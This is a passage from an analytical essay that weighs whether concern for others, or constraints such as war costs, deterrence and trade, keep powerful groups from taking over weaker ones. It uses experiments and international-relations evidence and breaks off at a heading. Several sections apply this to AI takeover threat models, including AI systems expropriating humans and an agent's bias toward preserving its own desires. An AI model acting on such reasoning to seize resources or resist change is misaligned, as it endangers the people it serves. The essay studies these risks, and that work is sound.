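*People Who Identify with All of Humanity*, a 2026 report of four studies in China, found that moral concern was highest for family and close friends, lower for groups such as fellow citizens, lower again for foreigners, and lowest for people such as murderers. The gap between foreigners and closer groups was smaller among people who identified strongly with humanity.

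Concern for foreigners also varies with politics. In *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019) asked more than 14,000 visitors to a website how much they identified with their community, their country and all humanity. Conservatives identified more with their country, and liberals more with humanity. The correlation between conservatism and identifying with humanity was −0.34, so ideology accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation.

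In a much smaller study, Waytz and colleagues gave people a fixed number of "moral units" to divide among sixteen circles, which ran from immediate family to everything in existence. Conservatives gave more of their units to human beings and to the inner circles than liberals did. When another group could give out as many units as they liked, liberals and conservatives did not differ in how many they gave, only in how they distributed them. Most participants in the website studies were liberals, and the pattern was less regular in Eastern Europe. If these answers reflect what people would do in office, an election could change how much weight a government gives to foreigners' welfare.

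A few people do care a great deal about strangers. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (2025) compared ordinary people with effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money or careers, and with people who had made extraordinary sacrifices for strangers. Both groups of altruists expressed more concern than ordinary people for outsiders and even for villains. The effective altruists expressed less concern than ordinary people for their own friends and family.

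Foreign aid gives a rough idea of how much countries will pay to help foreigners. In 2024 the rich countries in the OECD's Development Assistance Committee gave about 0.33 per cent of their combined national income in aid. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden reached the United Nations target of 0.7 per cent. The United States and several other donors made large cuts in 2025. OECD governments spend about a fifth of national income on pensions, health care and other social programmes at home, though much of that is closer to insurance than to charity.

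If we applied the first conversion to aid, α would be only about 0.003. That is too low, because the conversion leaves out the income recipients already have. Suppose the average person in a donor country has $50,000 a year and the average recipient has $2,500. For simplicity, suppose also that each donor supports one recipient with 0.33 per cent of income, or $165. The formula for List's experiment then gives α = 2,665/49,835, or about 0.05. Doubling the aid would raise α only to about 0.06, so the estimate depends much more on the gap in incomes than on the amount of aid. It probably still overstates concern for recipients, since governments also give aid to win allies and customers.

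### Returning lost wallets

The lost-wallet experiment gives a more cheerful picture, partly because the people in it didn't know they were being tested. In *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had research assistants hand in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. An assistant would give a wallet to an employee at a bank, hotel, post office, museum or public office, say he had found it in the street, and leave. The wallets were transparent and held a key, a shopping list, business cards with an email address and, in some cases, the local equivalent of $13.45.

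Employees reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with money. Wallets with money were reported more often in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, some wallets contained a larger sum, $94.15. Employees in these three countries reported 46 per cent of those without money, 61 per cent of those with the smaller sum and 72 per cent of those with the larger one. Only 29 per cent of a group of leading economists and 18 per cent of a sample of the public correctly predicted that reporting would rise with the sum. On average, the economists expected it to stay about level and then fall slightly, and the public expected a much steeper fall.

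Security cameras and witnesses made no meaningful difference, so fear of getting caught doesn't seem to explain the result. The returned wallets that the researchers collected still contained more than 98 per cent of their money.

Cohn and colleagues explain the result by two motives, concern for the owner and reluctance to feel like a thief. A key is valuable only to its owner, so people who report a wallet because it contains a key are showing concern for the owner. Including a key raised reporting by 9.2 percentage points. In a survey, people said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money, but a key made no reliable difference.

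So concern for the owner explains only part of people's honesty, and an aversion to being a thief seems to explain why honesty increases with the sum in the wallet. In the takeover condition, this aversion belongs in C, the cost of making an attempt, along with the soldier's refusal to fire on a crowd. The wallet results suggest that C can rise with G, the prize, and for small sums it can rise faster. If the same were true of countries, a richer target might be safer than a poorer one. But this would require the attackers to see themselves as thieves, and governments that invade usually don't describe what they are doing as theft.

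The experiment also tested a limited kind of honesty. As Scientific American pointed out, it doesn't show what happens to wallets that passers-by find in the street. The employees were at work, where handling lost property may be part of the job. The shopping list was in the local language to show that the owner lived in the country, so the employees were deciding whether to help a local person rather than a distant foreigner.

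Average reporting rates ranged from 14 to 76 per cent across countries, but part of the variation may come from the method. Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China*, repeated the experiment in Shanghai and Beijing with 660 wallets that held no money. In the original study, people in China had reported only 7 per cent of such wallets. Few Chinese people use email much, so Hung and colleagues put a code on the wallet that opened a page in WeChat, the country's main messaging app. This time 59.3 per cent of finders made contact. They caution against comparing the two rates directly, because other parts of the design differed and some of their wallets carried messages encouraging people to return them. They also found that some people suspected a scam. An unreturned wallet may therefore reflect inconvenience or distrust rather than a lack of concern.

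### Paying to destroy other people's money

Some people will give up money to make others poorer. In an experiment reported in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001), players could give up some of their own winnings to "burn" other players' winnings. A majority did so. *Disadvantageous inequalities, effort and money burning* (Celse, 2021) puts the share at about two thirds. *Fear the Evil Eye* (Zizzo) describes a second experiment, in which almost half of the players burned money and destroyed about 23 per cent of the others' earnings.

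If people burn others' money only because they dislike others' welfare, their α must be negative. Suppose that destroying another person's dollar costs the burner q dollars and that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. Burning changes the burner's satisfaction by −q − α, which is positive only if α is below −q. So someone who pays 25 cents to destroy a dollar has an α below −0.25. In the worked example, a group with an α of −0.25 would attempt a takeover at a 56 per cent chance of success, while an indifferent group would wait for a 70 per cent chance.

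Probably few of these players were so malicious in general. In Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, the richest players lost the most to burning, and Zizzo reports that about three quarters of the players in the second experiment seemed to care about evening out the ranking. Some people also burn others' money because they expect others to burn theirs first. Such envy and fear endanger strong groups more than weak ones, since a weak neighbour is usually poorer and less able to strike first. They could still matter when a poor but well-armed country borders a rich one.

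Experiments in many laboratories have also found burning. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, by Karakostas and colleagues, combined 95 studies in 38 countries, with 24,086 participants, in which people could reduce others' income without gaining any money. The rate of destruction varied widely between games. People destroyed more when the victim belonged to another group and when they would not meet the victim again. Both conditions are common in conquest, at least until the conqueror has to govern the people he has harmed.

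### Whether powerful people care less

The average person's α matters only if the people who could order a takeover resemble the average person. They might differ because power changes people, or because unusual people seek power.

Samuel Bendahan and colleagues tested the first possibility in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). They made some participants leaders, who decided how much they and their followers would earn. Leaders could increase their own earnings by choosing options that reduced the group's total. In an experiment with 478 people, leaders abused their position more when they had more followers or more options to choose from. In a second experiment, with 240 people, leaders made decisions over several rounds. Those who had scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. Abuse was worst among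 powerful leaders with high testosterone. The researchers assigned the power themselves, so selfish people seeking power can't explain why leaders with more of it behaved worse.

These participants were students dividing small sums over a few rounds in a laboratory, which is different from spending years in office. Evidence from real politicians is more encouraging. Daniel Enemark and colleagues (2016) compared candidates who had narrowly won local elections in Zambia with those who had narrowly lost. The winners were more inclined to repay kindness in experimental games, and because the elections were so close, holding office probably caused the difference. However, people who repay kindness may not care about those who have nothing to offer them.

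Whether selfish people seek power seems to depend on the country. In India, Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) had students roll dice in private and paid them more for higher reported numbers. Students whose reports were suspiciously high were more likely to want government jobs. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019) used a similar test in Denmark and found the opposite. This may be because a dishonest person can make more money in a corrupt government than in a clean one.

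Most of these people wanted to be officials, not rulers. Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues (2017) studied people who had won elections in Sweden, using tests that men had taken for military service. The politicians were on average more intelligent and had more aptitude for leadership than other Swedes, but the tests didn't measure concern for others. Raymond Fisman and colleagues (2015) measured something close to it among students at Yale Law School, many of whom go on to powerful jobs. Compared with a varied sample of Americans, the students were less fair-minded and cared much more about increasing the total payoff than about dividing it equally. People like this might oppose a war that destroyed more than it gained, but might not mind much who got the gains.

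Acting for a group can also make people less considerate. In 2003 Tim Wildschut and colleagues combined many experiments in which either two individuals or two groups played games like the one Romano and colleagues used, and found that groups cooperated considerably less. Members of a group can tell themselves that they are being greedy for their fellow members' sake, and they have more reason to distrust the other side. A cabinet may therefore put less weight on foreigners' welfare than its ministers would individually, so the α of a single player in a laboratory dictator game may overestimate the α of a sub-group.

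### Whether this much concern could prevent a takeover

The worked example set the gain at 100, the loss from failure at 200, the cost of trying at 10 and the harm to others at 300. With these numbers, a group will attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above 0.7/(1 − α). The table shows this threshold for some of the estimates of α.

| Source of the estimate | α | Chance of success above which the group attacks |
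|---|---|---|
| No concern at all | 0 | 70% |
| Foreign aid | 0.05 | 74% |
| Dictators who can take up to $5 | 0.20 | 88% |
| The same, with earned money | 0.36 | Never |
| Dictators who can only give | 0.39 | Never |

If ministers cared about foreigners as much as players in the dictator game care about an anonymous student in the next room, their concern would probably restrain them in most cases. If foreign aid is the better guide, their concern would hardly matter, because it would prevent an attack only when the chance of success was between 70 and 74 per cent, and few generals can estimate their chances that precisely. The estimate from aid seems more accurate for decisions about foreigners, because aid involves governments and large sums. For a coup against one's own people, the higher estimates of concern are more plausible.

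Even slight concern for others could matter if the harm were large enough. A group that gave its victims' welfare 5% as much weight as its own (α = 0.05) would refrain if they stood to lose more than twenty times what it would gain, even if it were certain to win without losses. Most people, for example, would probably not wipe out a foreign city to save a little on their fuel bills. But in many takeovers the victims lose much less relative to what the conqueror gains, and a conqueror who mainly wants taxes and obedience has selfish reasons to limit their losses. Concern at this level therefore does more to prevent massacres than to prevent domination.

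This calculation assumes that people's concern grows in proportion to the harm. If a minister cares only slightly more about the suffering of a million foreigners than about that of a thousand, the right-hand side of the condition is smaller than αL, and even a large L may not restrain him.

A country that relies on its neighbour's kindness also needs every leader who could attack it to care about its people, not just the average leader. Suppose that 36 per cent of leaders are indifferent to foreigners, the same as the share of dictator-game players who give nothing, and that each new leader is drawn at random. The chance that at least one of three successive leaders is indifferent is then 1 − 0.64³, or about 74 per cent. For five leaders it is about 89 per cent. Leaders are not drawn at random, and an indifferent leader may still have to persuade colleagues who care. But a weak country protected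 only by its neighbour's kindness would probably not stay safe for long.

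## Other explanations of why powerful groups hold back

Many weak countries have been safe for generations beside stronger ones that care little about them, so something other than kindness probably protects at least some of them. Constraint explanations attribute that protection to the left side of the takeover condition, pG − (1 − p)F − C > αpL. Under these explanations, an attempt is too likely to fail, brings too little, or takes too much to carry out, whatever the group feels about its victims. If one of them is right, the fourth premise of the argument, that shared goals explain restraint, is false.

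### War as a waste of resources

Wars usually destroy things that both sides want. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, points out that both sides would have done better to agree to the eventual settlement without fighting. So two states have a reason to bargain even if they agree about nothing else.

In his model, states A and B dispute something they can divide, such as territory. Each wants as large a share as possible and does not care about the other, so their goals are completely opposed. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and otherwise B does. Whoever wins, A loses c_A and B loses c_B from the fighting, as fractions of what the whole prize is worth to each. Fighting is therefore worth p − c_A to A, which will refuse any smaller share. It is worth 1 − p − c_B to B, which will let A have up to p + c_B. Both sides prefer any division that gives A a share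 between p − c_A and p + c_B to a war.

Suppose A has a 70 per cent chance of beating B in a war, and each side's losses from fighting would equal 10 per cent of the prize's value. Fighting is then worth 60 per cent of the prize to A and 20 per cent to B. Any division that gives A between 60 and 80 per cent is better for both of them than fighting.

This is a special case of the takeover condition. If A already has a share x and would lose all of it in a defeat, then G is 1 − x, F is x and C is c_A. The left side becomes

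p(1 − x) − (1 − p)x − c_A = p − x − c_A

so a selfish A attacks only if its share is below p − c_A, or 60 per cent in the example. A state that already has roughly what it could win by force has little reason to use force.

Goals still matter in the model, because Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of winning. A war that costs 10 units uses up a tenth of a prize worth 100 but half of a prize worth 20. Two states that want very little from each other therefore have high relative costs, c_A and c_B, even if a war would do hardly any damage. An observer can't tell from the model whether they are at peace because war is costly or because their goals are compatible.

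A bigger problem is that Fearon's model explains the absence of war, but a strong group can take over a weaker one without a war. If A were certain to win, fighting would only leave B worse off, so B would give up everything A asked for. In March 1939 Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague, and the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, signed his country over to Germany that night. Germany took control with almost no fighting.

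### Why bargaining can still fail

States know things about their own armies that their rivals don't, and they have reasons to bluff. Suppose B in the example wrongly puts its own chance of winning at 60 per cent instead of 30. It will hold out for at least half the prize while A still insists on 60 per cent, so no division satisfies both. They could try sharing what they know, but a weak state gains by seeming strong, and a strong state may have plans that work only as a surprise. Fearon's examples include the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese army, perhaps partly because it hid its strength so carefully.

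Fearon's other main reason is that states often can't make promises that anyone would believe. He compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's word. If A would win 80 per cent of the time by striking first but only 55 per cent by striking second, with the same costs as before, A will attack unless it gets at least 70 per cent. B will attack if A gets more than 65 per cent, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often been large enough to rule out every bargain, and thinks it more often makes other disputes harder to settle.

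Shifting power is the more common problem. Suppose A would have a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but a 70 per cent chance from next year onwards. Holding all the disputed land for a year is worth 1, and each side values each year at 90 per cent of the year before, so holding it for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A war reduces each side's payoff by 1.

If B attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If it waits, A might let it have all the land this year, which is worth 1. But from next year A will be strong enough to demand 80 per cent, because B could then do no better by fighting. The 20 per cent left to B is worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 2.8, less than the 6 B can expect from attacking now, so B attacks.

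Both sides would have preferred a deal in which B kept 65 per cent of the land for ever, which would be worth 6.5 to B and 3.5 to A, compared with 6 and 2 from a war. A would gladly promise this, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger, and B knows that. In general, B attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, and δ is the weight each side gives to the next year relative to this one.

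B fears the peace it would have to accept, rather than a later attack by A. Fearon thinks German leaders were willing to risk a general war in 1914 partly because they feared what would follow as Russia grew stronger.

The two sides may also be fighting over something they can't divide, as Francis I and Charles V were with Milan. Fearon gives this explanation little weight, since states can pay each other in money, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out building contracts. A lottery could give each ruler the same chance of getting Milan as a war would, without the deaths. But the loser would still have an army and might use it. Powell (2006) therefore argues that wars over indivisible things are really another case in which nobody can enforce the two sides' promises.

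Shared goals could make such promises believable. If A cared about B's people, or didn't much want the land, B would have less reason to fear A's future strength. So the alignment hypothesis might be right about periods when power shifts quickly, even if the waste of war is enough to keep the peace at other times.

### Alliances against the strong

A state that tries to dominate its neighbours may find all of them fighting it together. This is the main idea of balance-of-power theory, whose best-known modern defender was the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. States want to keep their independence, so when one becomes too strong, the others build up their armies or form alliances, even with states they dislike, as Britain and the Soviet Union did against Nazi Germany. In the takeover condition, this resistance lowers p and raises F.

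Balancing works only if the allies act early enough. Suppose one state has 40 units of strength and its three neighbours have 20 each. Together the neighbours have 60 and can stop it, but each would like the other two to do the fighting. If they all wait, the strong state can take them one at a time. If it can use the strength it captures, it will have 60 units after the first conquest, and the remaining two neighbours will have 40 between them.

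*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examined eight cases from more than two thousand years of history, most of them outside modern Europe, and found no general tendency towards balance. One state often came to dominate, and factors outside balance-of-power theory best explained whether this happened. One of the most complete failures of balancing was in China, which the political scientist Victoria Hui covers in her chapter *The Triumph of Domination in the Ancient Chinese System* (2007). The state of Qin spent generations breaking up hostile alliances with bribes and separate deals, then conquered its six main rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BC.

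Daniel Nexon, who reviewed four books on balance-of-power theory, concludes in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009) that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory, though he thinks there is a case for a weak one.

Even when balancing succeeds, it does not easily explain restraint. Coalitions defeated Napoleon and Hitler, but only after both had conquered much of Europe, so the prospect of a coalition had not deterred them. It may have deterred other rulers whom we never hear about. Balancing also does little to explain why strong states spare very small ones, because conquering a small neighbour adds too little to a great power's strength to alarm the others.

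### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons let a state do terrible damage to a much stronger enemy on its own. In the worked example from earlier, the attacker's loss from failure, F, is 200, and a selfish group attempts a takeover if its chance of success is above 70 per cent. If failure means losing its cities, F might be 20,000, and the group would need a chance of success above 99.5 per cent. This holds whatever the defender's values are, so deterrence could keep the peace between states with thoroughly opposed goals.

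A threat of nuclear retaliation has to be believable, and carrying it out would often be suicidal. Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would sacrifice New York to save Paris, and France built its own bomb. The threat is even harder to believe when the attacker takes only a little territory. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear bombs, Pakistani troops occupied mountain posts on the Indian side of the Line of Control in Kashmir. In both cases the attacker correctly bet that nobody would start a nuclear war over so small an area.

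Deterrence also can't explain most of this restraint. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and although a few dozen others rely on an ally's, many weak countries have no such protection from the strongest state near them. Deterrence can't explain why the United States leaves Costa Rica alone, or why it held back during its nuclear monopoly, when nobody could have retaliated in kind.

Deterrence also depends partly on the attacker's goals, because F depends on what the attacker minds losing. In 1957 Mao Zedong told a meeting of communist leaders that if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would survive and socialism would win. China was more cautious in practice than this suggests. But an attacker that really didn't mind losing its cities would have a small F, and threatening those cities wouldn't deter it.

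### Whether conquest still pays

A conqueror gains only what it can extract from the people it has conquered. The political scientist Stephen Brooks argued in 1999 that conquerors could now extract much less from the most advanced economies. International companies spread production over many countries, so an invader who captures a factory may get only one stage of a long process. Taiwan's chip factories, for example, depend on Dutch machines that need foreign parts and maintenance. Knowledge-based industries also need skilled people who are free to talk, travel and start companies, and many of them would leave or work badly under an occupation. These changes lower G in the takeover condition.

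Suppose a country produces goods worth 100 a year. If an occupier could keep production at 60, take half of that and spend 5 on its garrison, it would make 25 a year. If production fell to 20, the occupier would make only 5 a year with the same policy and might never recover the cost of the invasion.

Peter Liberman, in his 1996 book *Does Conquest Pay?*, gives evidence that conquest was often profitable in the industrial age. In cases such as the German occupation of western Europe in the Second World War and Soviet rule in eastern Europe afterwards, he found that ruthless occupiers had extracted a great deal. By later estimates, French payments to Germany came to roughly a third of France's output in 1941 and 1942, and about half in 1943. Most people kept going to work, because they needed to eat and resistance was dangerous. A modern society has more to take than a poor one, and it has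 tax offices, registers and railways that an occupier can use.

Both may be right, because Brooks's argument concerns changes in production that mostly came after Liberman's cases. But Brooks limits his argument to the most advanced economies. An oil well can keep producing when the local people are hostile to its owner, which is one reason Kuwait was a tempting target for Iraq in 1990. The returns also have to be low by the leader's own standards. A leader who wants a province for its holy places, or as a base, may not mind that it loses money.

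Liberman's emphasis on ruthlessness also brings values back into the explanation. An occupier who won't shoot hostages extracts less, so conquest may pay badly for modern democracies partly because their citizens care about the victims and won't accept the methods that would make it pay. An occupier without that concern, human or otherwise, would face a higher G.

### Law and trade

Matthew Barnett thinks economics already explains why agents with different values and unequal power live together peacefully. In standard economic models, they trade because both sides gain, and they support stable laws because everyone with property benefits from secure ownership. Robbing the weak also tends to be a poor way to get rich. A billionaire could overpower almost any low-paid worker, but has much better ways to make money.

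Barnett applies this to AI systems. If they became far more productive than humans, they could become far richer by selling their work, and fighting humans would be an unnecessary expense. They would also have a reason to protect property rights in general, because an AI system that helped to rob humans could be robbed next. He compares this to the situation of people over 80, who are mostly too old to work or fight but keep their savings and pensions. Other people worry that if the state could seize the wealth of the old, it might take theirs too. In the takeover condition, trade lowers G, the law raises F, and the damage a seizure does to the legal order adds to C.

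But gains from trade don't make it worthwhile to respect other people's property. Suppose a weak people grow 10 tonnes of grain a year on their land, and a strong neighbour makes a profit worth 2 tonnes by trading with them. If the neighbour's machines could grow 100 tonnes on the same land, the neighbour would gain much more by taking the land. Economists' argument from comparative advantage, that even a less productive party has something worth selling, depends on the assumption that each side keeps what it owns. One of Barnett's critics applies this problem to AI, arguing that once AI systems enforced the laws themselves, humans would have almost no leverage and not much to sell, and mining their cities for raw materials might be worth more than their labour.

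Barnett replies that humans could live on capital and something like pensions, and that AI systems might uphold humans' rights to these because newer systems would one day make them obsolete too. AI systems would have good reason to do this if they expected to grow weak under the same laws that protected humans. The argument is less persuasive if they could write a law that protected old AI systems and left humans out. European governments did something similar when they respected one another's colonies but not the rights of the people living there. The comparison with old people also works partly because nearly everyone expects to be old and has parents they love.

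Hume had considered almost the same case in 1751, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. He imagined a rational species that lived among humans but was too weak to ever "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought humans ought to treat such creatures gently but would owe them no justice. The creatures could own nothing and would have to immediately hand over whatever humans wanted. Hume believed that rules of property exist because they are useful to people who can help or hurt each other, so they have no purpose between parties this unequal. He added that Europeans' great superiority over Native Americans had tempted Europeans to imagine that they were in the same position as the humans in his example, and to throw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity.

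Hume's weak species could still hope for kindness, so in the terms used here its protection would depend on α. On his account, law and trade do much to keep the peace among rough equals, but concern for others is the only protection for anyone too weak to help or hurt the strong.

### Mutual benefit, avoidance and indifference

The essay that most explicitly rejects the alignment hypothesis lists three ways powerful parties with different goals can coexist. Many of its examples involve animals, where shared human values cannot be the explanation.

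In the first kind, both parties benefit. Ethiopian wolves walk among herds of geladas, a type of monkey, and leave the young geladas alone, apparently because the herds make it easier to catch rodents. Humans could wipe out bees but protect them because they pollinate crops. When parties avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish do, keeping out of the way is easier than fighting. Most of the time, the stronger party ignores the weaker one, as humans rarely think about plankton. Mutual benefit and indifference both keep G low, and avoidance is attractive when C is high.

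None of these explanations depends on concern for the weaker party, so if they account for most human peace, the fourth premise is wrong. But some of them don't prevent a takeover. A beekeeper, for example, controls where the bees live and takes their honey. By the essay's own account, indifference has also been disastrous for many rainforest species because they lived where humans wanted to do something else. A group of people can lose its land to others' indifference in the same way.

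Greater ability could make AI systems more or less dangerous, depending on whether the effort needed to destroy a rival falls faster than the effort needed to cooperate with it or avoid it. According to the essay, greater ability shouldn't make them more dangerous, because it would make cooperation and avoidance easier as well as destruction. This doesn't follow. Suppose that getting rid of a rival takes 100 units of effort and avoiding it takes 10. If greater ability cuts these to 1 and 5, both become easier, but getting rid of the rival now takes less effort than avoiding it. The essay is right that high ability alone doesn't settle the matter, but that is a reason for uncertainty, not for expecting past patterns to continue.

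### Limited appetites and aversion to risk

A group may also hold back because it wants little or doesn't like to gamble. Grace notes that people plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years ahead, so few have projects that could use a whole world's resources. She also suggests that employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules to people who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. If she is right, large organisations consist mostly of people who aren't looking for unusual routes to power.

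Like Grace and Carlsmith, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, holds that power can be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing. He then considers a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random. Each way the world could turn out gets an independent random score, and the agent picks the act with the highest expected score. Between any two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. But he does find three weak biases, toward acts that leave less to chance, acts that give the agent more choices later, and, in many decisions, acts that preserve its present desires.

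To see why later choices matter, suppose five prizes come up one at a time, and taking one ends the game. The first prize has only a one-in-five chance of being the agent's favourite, so the agent waits four times out of five. But Gallow denies that this amounts to a general desire for power. A plan to exterminate humanity, for example, might leave more to chance than the alternatives, because the result would depend on how people fought back. And even if an agent is more likely to choose one act than another, it may still be very unlikely to choose it.

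Gallow's result is most useful for agents we know nothing about, but we know a good deal about human groups. A ministry that would like 100 tanks would usually also like 110, whereas Gallow assigns those two outcomes unrelated random scores. Resources help such groups with most of what they want, but the losses and risks involved in getting those resources might hold them back.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom gives several reasons why a human group might not use a decisive advantage. People and governments usually get less out of each extra unit of a resource, so a person won't normally bet everything she owns on an even chance of doubling it, and a state won't normally risk all its territory for a 10 per cent chance of having ten times as much. People may also settle for results that are good enough, or refuse to do certain things whatever the benefits. Bostrom adds that members of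 a human group have to worry that one of them might betray the plan or take it over. He warns that an AI system need not have any of these limits.

Diminishing returns affect both G and F. Suppose welfare rises with the logarithm of territory, as the earlier estimates of α assumed for money. A state with an even chance of doubling or halving its territory gains 25 per cent on average. But doubling raises its welfare by ln 2 and halving lowers it by the same amount, so the gamble leaves its expected welfare unchanged. If the gamble also brings any other losses, the state holds back.

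This restraint disappears as victory becomes certain, because a state that dislikes gambling has no objection to a sure win. Some leaders don't seem to have had this restraint. Napoleon already dominated most of continental Europe when he invaded Russia in 1812, and Fearon mentions Hitler as a possible exception to his assumption that leaders don't enjoy gambling with their states.

Limited appetites are different because they can restrain a group even when it is certain to win. They also make goals more compatible, so they fit the third premise on one reading. But an AI system with equally modest appetites would hold back too.

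### What the explanations predict

The explanations' predictions differ most clearly when one side becomes much stronger, or when the two sides' values diverge while their relative strength stays the same.

| Explanation | Terms it changes | If the power gap widens | If values diverge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment hypothesis | α and G | Restraint continues | Restraint weakens |
| Waste of war | C, and G through settlements | There is little fighting, but the weak concede more | Little changes, unless each side starts to want more of what the other has |
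| Balancing | p and F | Restraint ends once no coalition could win | Little changes, unless allies quarrel |
| Nuclear deterrence | F | Restraint continues while the weaker side can retaliate | Little changes, unless the attacker stops minding its losses |
| Low returns to conquest | G | Restraint continues while the conqueror needs willing workers | Little changes, unless the attacker becomes more ruthless |
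| Law and trade | G, F and C | Restraint ends when the weak have no leverage and little to sell | Little changes |
| Avoidance | C | Restraint ends if attacking becomes cheaper than keeping away | Little changes |
| Indifference | G | Deliberate attacks stay rare, but accidental harm grows | It depends on what the new goals require |
| Limited appetites | G | Restraint continues | It depends on whether the new goals have limits |
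| Aversion to risk | G and F | Restraint ends as success becomes certain | Little changes, unless the new leaders like to gamble |

The alignment hypothesis predicts continued restraint only if α is large enough, or G small enough, for alignment alone to hold a group back. In the worked example, the α estimated from foreign aid is too small for alignment alone to do so.

Historical events rarely change how closely two groups' goals align without also changing p, the chance that an attack would succeed. Iran's 1979 revolution replaced a secular monarchy with a government whose values were much further from those of Iraq's rulers, and Iraq invaded the next year, as the alignment hypothesis might predict. But the revolutionaries had also purged the Iranian officer corps and broken with the United States, which supplied most of the country's weapons, so Iraq's leaders had reason to think that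 p had risen too.

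## Whether states with similar goals fight less

If shared goals restrain powerful groups, states whose governments want similar things should have fewer armed disputes with each other than other states do. Political scientists have tested this on thousands of pairs of states, controlling for other influences on the risk of war, such as distance, relative power, trade and type of government. Their results are the most direct statistical evidence on the argument's fourth premise, that coinciding goals explain restraint. In the best-known tests, governments that act alike in world politics fight each other less, but it is much harder to show that their goals are the reason.

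### Inferring goals from alliances

Nobody can observe what a government wants, so researchers infer it from what the government does. An older method compares two states' alliances. For each state, researchers go through all the countries in the world and note which are its allies. They then count the countries on which the two lists differ. In its simplest form, the usual score is

S = 1 − 2D/N

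where N is the number of countries and D is the number on which the lists differ. S is 1 if the lists are identical and −1 if they are opposites.

Most countries aren't allied with most others, so two countries' lists of allies can match mainly because both are mostly blank. Suppose there are 100 countries, and two rivals have 10 allies each, with none in common. Their lists differ on 20 countries, so S is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, which makes the rivals look rather similar. Häge (2011), in *Choice or Circumstance?*, shows the same problem with real states. Measured by S, Britain's interests were considerably closer to China's than to those of the United States throughout the Cold War.

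Häge recommends scores that correct for agreement by chance. One of them, Cohen's kappa, subtracts from 1 the ratio of the observed rate of disagreement to the rate expected by chance. If the two rivals had each picked 10 allies at random, their lists would differ on about 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of countries. Their lists differ on 20 per cent, so kappa is 1 − 0.20/0.18, or about −0.11, which means their choices of allies are slightly less alike than random choices would be.

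Alliances may be a poor sign of shared goals, in which case a better formula doesn't help. *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity* (2026) points out that 56 per cent of the alliances in a standard dataset include a promise by members not to attack each other, while only about 35 per cent include a promise of defence. States often make non-aggression promises because they don't trust each other. The dataset counts a 1997 treaty between Russia and Ukraine as a non-aggression alliance, and Russia seized Crimea seventeen years later. The same dataset lists no alliance between the United States and Israel as of 1991, although the two have grown closer since.

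### Inferring goals from votes

Votes in the United Nations General Assembly are the main alternative measure. Nearly every state is a member, they all vote on the same resolutions, and voting takes few resources. Gartzke (2000), in *Preferences and the Democratic Peace*, explains why this last feature is an advantage. Someone who prefers Ferraris to Fords may still own a Ford because of the price, so expensive choices are a poor guide to what people want. His measure, affinity, is a rank correlation between two states' votes, ranging from 1 when their voting patterns match perfectly to −1 when they are opposite.

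On matters it cares little about, a government may trade its vote in the UN General Assembly for aid or follow a patron, even if their goals differ. The most extreme cases were Ukraine and Belarus, which had their own seats from 1945 although both were part of the Soviet Union. They voted with Moscow because Moscow controlled them, so votes can be most alike where a takeover has already succeeded. A researcher who treated those votes as a measure of goals would find nearly identical goals and no wars, and might conclude that shared goals had kept the peace.

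How often two states agree also depends on which questions come to a vote. Suppose two states always agree about economic development and always disagree about disarmament. If the Assembly votes 80 times on development and 20 times on disarmament, they agree 80 per cent of the time. If it votes 40 times on development and 60 times on disarmament the next year, they agree only 40 per cent of the time, though neither state's views have changed.

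Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, try to solve this by estimating each state's "ideal point", its preferred position on a line running from opposing the American-led liberal order to supporting it. They look for the positions that best explain how states voted from 1946 to 2012, and use the content of resolutions to make different years comparable. In the example, they could treat a resolution that came back unchanged as a fixed marker, and would find that neither state had moved.

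Two states can be at the same point on this line and still want the same piece of land. Suppose they agree on 95 of 100 resolutions but both claim a river valley that the Assembly never discusses. If the Assembly did vote on the valley and they took opposite sides, their agreement would fall only from 95 to 94 per cent, even though the valley is the one thing they might fight about. Thailand and Cambodia both belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and they fought over their border in July 2025.

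The Security Council handles questions of war and peace, but it has few contested votes, so researchers can't learn much from them about what states want on vital security matters. For this reason, Bailey, Lee and Voeten use members' speeches instead in *Estimating State Preferences from United Nations Security Council Speeches*.

### Voting alike and armed disputes

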